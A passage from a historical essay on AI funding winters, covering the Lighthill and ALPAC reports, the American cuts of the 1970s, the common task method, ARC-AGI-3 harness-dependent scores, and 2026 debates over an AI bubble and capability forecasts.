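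Lighthill approved of A and C, although he found disappointments in both. He thought B had failed and that researchers would give it up within 25 years. Agar points out that in the mid-1960s Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them. Lighthill's scheme is so similar that Agar thinks it must have come, directly or indirectly, from Michie.

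Lighthill's main technical argument was that the combinatorial explosion made programs that worked on small, tidy problems fail on realistic ones. A program that plans ahead by trying out possibilities, with b options at each of d steps, faces b^d sequences. With ten options a step, there are a million sequences for six steps and a trillion for twelve, so a computer a million times faster could look only twelve steps ahead instead of six. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Designers could avoid it by building in detailed knowledge of a particular problem, but that knowledge was little help with other problems.

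McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. No doubt they had, but they hadn't found a general way around it. Haigh notes that when researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity in the 1970s, many of AI's central problems turned out to be NP-complete or worse, which means that no known method solves them quickly in every case. These results supported Lighthill's point about the combinatorial explosion. His conclusion that the bridge was therefore not worth building needed another argument, because a method can be useless in the worst case and still work well on the cases people care about.

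Agar finds that other argument in Lighthill's career. Lighthill had always held that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He is said to have waited sixteen months to publish his founding paper on the noise made by moving air so that he could rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. He thought that automation solved industrial problems and brain research helped explain the brain, but that the bridge did neither. On this reading, broken promises were only part of his complaint, and he would probably have disliked the bridge even if its builders had made modest claims for it.

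Like Pierce in the 1969 letter, Lighthill speculated about researchers' motives. He suggested that men who built robots might be compensating for being unable to give birth. Michie recalls that when Lighthill visited Edinburgh in 1972, he asked to see Freddy, the laboratory's robot, but did not want anyone to switch it on or explain it to him.

### The replies, the debate and the cuts

In *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the council published the survey alongside replies from four academics, who disagreed about it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, agreed that AI's main justification was the light it could throw on human thought. He objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than about its software. The psychologist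 Stuart Sutherland defended the bridge category, B, and thought the letter should stand for "basic" research. Michie rejected the report outright.

Lighthill then debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London in 1973. The BBC televised the debate under the title "The general purpose robot is a mirage". McCarthy later recalled an exchange the BBC had left out. He had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and Lighthill, a leading expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy regretted the cut because the answer would have helped viewers judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. McCarthy is the only source for the story, but it fits the principle Agar describes.

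The effect was quick in Edinburgh. The Freddy project lost its support in February 1973, two months before the report came out, though officials had been circulating the text since the previous year. Michie writes that funding collapsed and that most of the trained researchers found jobs overseas. AI research survived at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

The Alvey programme brought back large-scale government funding in Britain in 1983, but its officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and used "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. The change resembled part of McDermott's worst case, in which researchers hurriedly renamed their projects, except that in Britain the government did the renaming.

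Lighthill disagreed. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he said that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Michie and Lighthill were both defending themselves. But in October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that AI work there had not flourished, at least financially.

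| | ALPAC, 1966 | Lighthill, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One application, mostly Russian into English | AI research as a whole, with British funding in view |
| Authorship | A committee that included two former machine translation researchers | One mathematician from outside the field |
| Evidence | Experiments, prices, delivery times and testimony | Two months of reading, letters and conversations |
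| Recommendations | Fund computational linguistics and better translation methods | Back automation and brain research, but not the bridge between them |
| Effect | Prolonged a decline in funding that had already begun | Helped reverse a plan for more support, and the Edinburgh robot project closed |

Michie also compared the two reports and preferred ALPAC. He thought its members' expertise assured linguists and computer scientists that nobody had taken the decision lightly. He overstated how well the field received it. Macdonald said that his Georgetown colleagues were "vehement" about the report and complained that the committee had not talked to them. But Michie was right about the difference in evidence. Critics can rework ALPAC's sums, and often find fault with them, but they mostly have to argue with Lighthill's judgement.

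The Lighthill report seems to have had a clearer effect than the ALPAC report, although its evidence was weaker. The most likely reason is that much of British AI depended on one funding council, whose chairman had asked for the report, while American researchers could apply to several agencies.

### Congress and the American cuts

Some histories say that Lighthill's report also encouraged American funders to cut back. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have had such a wide effect. He points instead to Congress, which worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, and so barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose.

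Haigh dates this law to 1973, the same year as Lighthill's report, but the restriction is usually called the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969. The earlier date makes Lighthill less important in the United States, because ARPA had been under pressure to show military results for more than three years before his report was published. It also means that the law alone can't explain the shortage of money, which AI researchers noticed only from about 1974. ARPA started its speech program in between. The program's written targets may show the agency adapting to the law, but it still provided new money for AI.

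The agency's disappointment was probably a third cause. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, said that researchers had promised ARPA too much and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal. He recalled talk at the agency that some of them would be "taught a lesson" through deep cuts to contracts worth two million dollars a year. This explanation is closer to the usual story than the law or Lighthill is, but it doesn't depend on an outside report, because the agency could see what its contractors had delivered.

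### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues more broadly that AI as a field did not have a winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year from 1973 to 1978, compared with about 19 percent a year before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

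He adds two smaller pieces of evidence. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s in a large collection of English-language books. Its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

These figures rule out a shrinking field, but they are weak evidence about funding. People could join SIGART without a grant, and a student who joined in 1976 counted the same as a laboratory director who had just lost a contract. Membership of an American society is also poor evidence about Britain. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories that relied on large defence contracts may have suffered. He suggests that people from those laboratories wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, so the field came to remember their funding cuts as a winter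 for everyone. That explanation is plausible, but yearly budgets would test it much better than membership figures.

Kenneth Church argues the opposite, that Pierce's arguments helped cause severe funding winters. He and Haigh disagree less than it seems, because Church is mainly concerned with language and speech, while Haigh counts everyone in AI. Church's claim is weak for speech research outside Bell Labs, given ARPA's program. It is much stronger for translation, where even Haigh writes that American funding "dried up" after ALPAC.

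## Lessons drawn for today's AI claims and forecasts

The American government resumed funding speech and translation research in the mid-1980s. In several talks, Mark Liberman has credited this to Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA. Pierce had accused the speech field of glamour and deceit, which he said blinded the researchers who took the money as much as the officials who gave it. Wayne needed a program in which people could fool neither the funders nor themselves. Liberman thinks no other kind could have won American funding at the time.

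### Scores instead of demonstrations

Wayne's answer was what people now call the common task method. It has four steps:

1. The funder defines a task and a measure of success in advance.
2. Every group builds its system with the same data. The Linguistic Data Consortium, whose founding director was Liberman, distributes much of it.
3. A neutral body, in Wayne's program the National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps back the test data and scores every system in the same way.
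4. The groups improve their systems and take the test again, at first about twice a year.

For speech, the usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the machine got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it added and N the number the speaker said. An official can follow this figure from year to year without knowing how the systems work. ARPA's speech program of the 1970s had also set targets, but its best-known scores were hard to compare because they came from different grammars.

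Many people disliked Wayne's idea. Liberman sums up the doubts of engineers who thought like Pierce as "you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." Speech researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. In Liberman's account, the method won them over because it worked. Officials could start a program without trusting anyone's promises and could see whether it was making progress. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour and keeping whatever raised the score. Some groups took part without funding.

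Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the main computational linguistics conferences used statistics in 1990, but nearly all did a decade later. Wayne's tests were only part of the reason. Church also points to the large bodies of text that had become available, and to a funding winter that made researchers want results they could count on. But shared tests probably helped people accept methods for which they had no good theory. Church and Liberman think the same happened later with neural networks, which researchers had been slow to appreciate partly because they couldn't check whether the idea was any good.

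### Church's objection

Church thinks scores answer only part of Pierce's complaint. Pierce wrote that success in speech recognition was hard to gauge "even when statistics are given", and Church takes this to cover both demonstrations and the scores that researchers now need in order to publish. He says most replies to Pierce leave open what such scores mean and whether pattern matching is science. One example he gives is a 1993 reply by Roe and Wilpon, who argued that speech recognition had become a commercial reality. They also reported that recognisers were quite accurate in the laboratory but made many more errors in real conditions, which is close to what Pierce had said.

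Church reads Pierce as wanting scientists to judge science by peer review, and buyers to judge applied work by its speed, cost and quality. A benchmark score can't replace either judgment, because it doesn't show scientists why a system works or buyers whether it is worth the price.

Church is right about the letter, but Pierce is very unlikely to have objected to scores themselves. His committee ran a rating experiment with 36 raters and asked for better ways to measure translation quality. He objected to figures that held only under narrow conditions, and to work from which nobody learned anything. A common task can avoid the problem of narrow conditions if its own are close to real use. It does little to ensure that anyone learns something, because a group can raise its score every hour without finding out why it rose.

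Mitchell also objects that researchers have named tests "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" after the skill they hoped to measure. When a program beat people on one of these tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than humans. Some programs had learned statistical patterns in the test material that let them answer correctly without having the skill. Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

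### Two scores for one model

A recent result shows how much test conditions can matter even when the organisers are careful. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. Its organiser, ARC Prize, does not discuss Pierce in its analysis, so the comparison with him is this report's own. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains for the earlier versions, the organisers report top scores only on puzzles they have withheld, so companies can't pick material to suit their programs the way Paul Garvin did for the 1954 translation demonstration.

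In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference lay in the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that sets which tools the model can use and what it retains between requests. On the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The adapted setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. At Astra's low reasoning setting, the gap was wider, 17.5 percent versus 98 percent.

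The pattern recurred in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 100 percent only with the adapted setup. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Both scores are legitimate. The standard one compares different companies' models on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what the model can do with features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize publishes and labels both. Pierce's worry about glamour applies when someone quotes only the higher score, as OpenAI did at the start of its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

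Even the higher score doesn't show what the model is useful for. ARC Prize called the September result a major milestone but not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals. Marcus (2026), a persistent critic of the industry's claims, was also impressed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but he expected "loads of problems" when people gave the model open-ended work.

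### How Pierce's own forecasts turned out

Pierce was right about the machines of his time, and even Hutchins and McCarthy, who criticised him on much else, largely agreed.

Pierce's near-term forecasts were better for translation than for speech recognition. ALPAC, which saw no immediate prospect of useful unedited translation, was more accurate than Georgetown's project director, who in 1967 still expected it within a few years. In speech recognition, Pierce could not see a worthwhile use even for limited systems. Yet by the early 1970s Threshold Technology was selling the VIP-100, a small-vocabulary recogniser, and customers used such machines for quality control and sorting parcels.

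His claim about understanding is harder to score because it is conditional. He called the phonetic typewriter impossible unless it had something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, so a working machine would prove him wrong only if it lacked them.

The statistical recognisers of the 1990s are evidence against Pierce's view, since they came fairly close to the goal by counting which words tend to follow which. Mitchell gives grounds for extending this argument to neural networks. She lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. In 2021 she thought it clear that neural networks did not understand the data they processed in the way people do, because their errors were so unlike human errors. If so, machines got good at language without meeting Pierce's condition.

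More recent language models make it more plausible that machines are beginning to have the intelligence Pierce asked for. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact notes on objects and rules, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated, though he said nobody knew how robust the ability was. If a model like this transcribes speech well, a defender of Pierce can say that this intelligence is the reason. But Pierce never explained how to tell whether a machine has it, so his defenders could say this about almost any success.

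The reasoning behind the claim is easier to test. Pierce thought people depend on context because the sounds alone carry too little information. Context gives listeners almost no help with single words from a large vocabulary. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* compares a human error rate of 2.3 percent on such a task with a projected rate of about 90 percent for the recognisers of the time. The projection is unreliable, according to the post, and single words are easier to hear than conversation on a noisy train. Still, the gap suggests that people were much better than machines at hearing the sounds, as well as at guessing from context.

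### Which research would pay off

Pierce was worst at predicting which research would succeed. In 2008 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira wrote on his blog, Earning My Turns, that ALPAC seemed to have got the future of language processing "exactly wrong". The committee had placed its hopes in linguists who would use computers to test subtler theories against more data. Four decades later, Pereira wrote, few linguists worked that way. The most remarkable progress was arguably in statistical machine translation, which uses existing texts to learn how words and phrases in two languages correspond.

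Pereira found the mistake odd because statistical translation drew on communication theory and code-breaking, ideas that should have come naturally to Pierce, who had published with Claude Shannon. He thinks the new formal theories of grammar had captured the committee's imagination. He also credits the steady, measurable progress of statistical speech recognition with finally undoing ALPAC's influence and bringing DARPA funding back to translation.

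In its defence, ALPAC wanted agencies to fund computational linguistics as a science, whatever its practical value, and not simply as a route to better translation. Pierce was also right that small models of language misled people and that the work had to be done on a large scale. But Pereira is right on his main point, that the committee did not see that counting words in large collections of text might get further than a better theory of grammar.

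Few people do well at this kind of forecast. In 2011 Church suggested that approaches based on linguistic theory and logic would return to favour in the 2010s, and that students would then need Pierce's arguments again. Neural networks came back instead, as Church and Liberman acknowledge.

Pierce's record looks much better than that of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Mitchell quotes Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work that a man can do. Church quotes another version from the same year, in which Simon expected machines that could replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years". Simon also expected a well-tested theory of human thought and its links with emotion in that time. None of this had happened by 1985. Shannon was also wrong in 1961, when he expected something close to a science-fiction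 robot within 10 or 15 years.

The comparison flatters Pierce because he had the easier task. He said particular products were not close, while Simon set a deadline for machines to do everything. Most AI promises with a target date are not met on time. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026), a Chinese study of AI companies and bubbles, examined 239 public promises with a target year and found that about 10 percent came true on time. For self-driving cars, 6 out of 95 did. Anyone who bet against every such date would therefore have a good record without knowing anything about the technology.

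But a prediction that misses its deadline can still come true, and cautious forecasts fail too. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected that AI might still need many more actions than people even when it solved a puzzle. Astra overturned that expectation about six months after the release.

### Winters and bubbles

People still use AI winters as a warning, though often without Pierce. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises language researchers on how to talk to journalists, and argues that modest expectations cost the field little compared with a sudden collapse of public interest. Wilson takes the history from the computer scientist James Hendler, who named three causes of the 1980s winter:

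- American government funding had fallen in the 1970s, and the effect came five to ten years late because approved projects ran their course.
- AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, programs built on specialists' rules, although these were successful in industry.
- Computers that could run AI programs had become much cheaper, which upset the way research was organised.

Wilson follows Hendler in quoting Lighthill on the reasons for the funding cuts. The paper is for language researchers, but it discusses neither Pierce nor ALPAC. Wilson says it is hard to establish whether Hendler's conditions hold now, and recommends explaining what words such as "reason" mean when applied to a program and reminding the public of useful work it no longer thinks of as AI, such as spam detection.

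Huxiu counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026) discusses whether AI will repeat the dot-com crash of 2000. That crash is a closer comparison than the 1970s because private investors and lenders now supply much of the money for AI, whereas ALPAC and Lighthill advised public bodies that paid for research.

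The case against another winter starts from this difference. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can pay for AI out of profitable businesses, as Phoenix notes, and AI already brings in orders and revenue from cloud services, software and industry. No single official could cut off their funding the way the head of one British research council could cut off Edinburgh's. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, while ALPAC had been worried about $20 million over ten years.

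Huxiu also found that investors have tended to move from one kind of AI to another instead of leaving the field. Funding fell by 67 percent for computer vision and 86 percent for office automation, but total private investment in AI never halved for long. This is weak evidence about the 1970s, because the funding that researchers remembered losing in that decade came from governments.

Progress is also easier to check than it was in ALPAC's time. Faisal reports that in ARC Prize's competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, the winning score on withheld puzzles rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

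The case for caution is mainly about debt. Huxiu puts AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion, and finds that investment in information equipment and software is a larger share of the American economy than at the height of the dot-com boom. Phoenix cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 circular financing deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers or customers also finance each other. Nearly $1 trillion of shares and debt in these deals supports about $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If the revenue falls short, lenders as well as shareholders could lose money.

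### Whether money could fall and whether progress could stop

A fall in funding would not by itself show that AI had stopped improving. Cahn, who invests in young companies, writes in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that spending on data centres has become unsustainable while capabilities are "jumping upwards". Marcus is much less impressed by the technology and has warned since 2023 that it might fail financially. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he nevertheless accepts that the systems may be improving and doubts only that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. Both men have positions to defend, but they agree that funding could fall while AI is still improving.

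Forecasts about capabilities need different evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily check success and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

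The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all its authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Neither group expects capabilities to stall. They differ more over whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to research where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. Unlike Pierce's "immediate prospect", the 2027 forecast has a date, so people will soon be able to check whether it was right.

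Progress also depends more on money now than it did in Pierce's time. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM could develop statistical speech recognition in the 1970s without ARPA's money because IBM was willing to pay for it. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop. If lenders and shareholders pulled back, companies would probably have to postpone projects of that size, and progress could slow even if the methods still worked.
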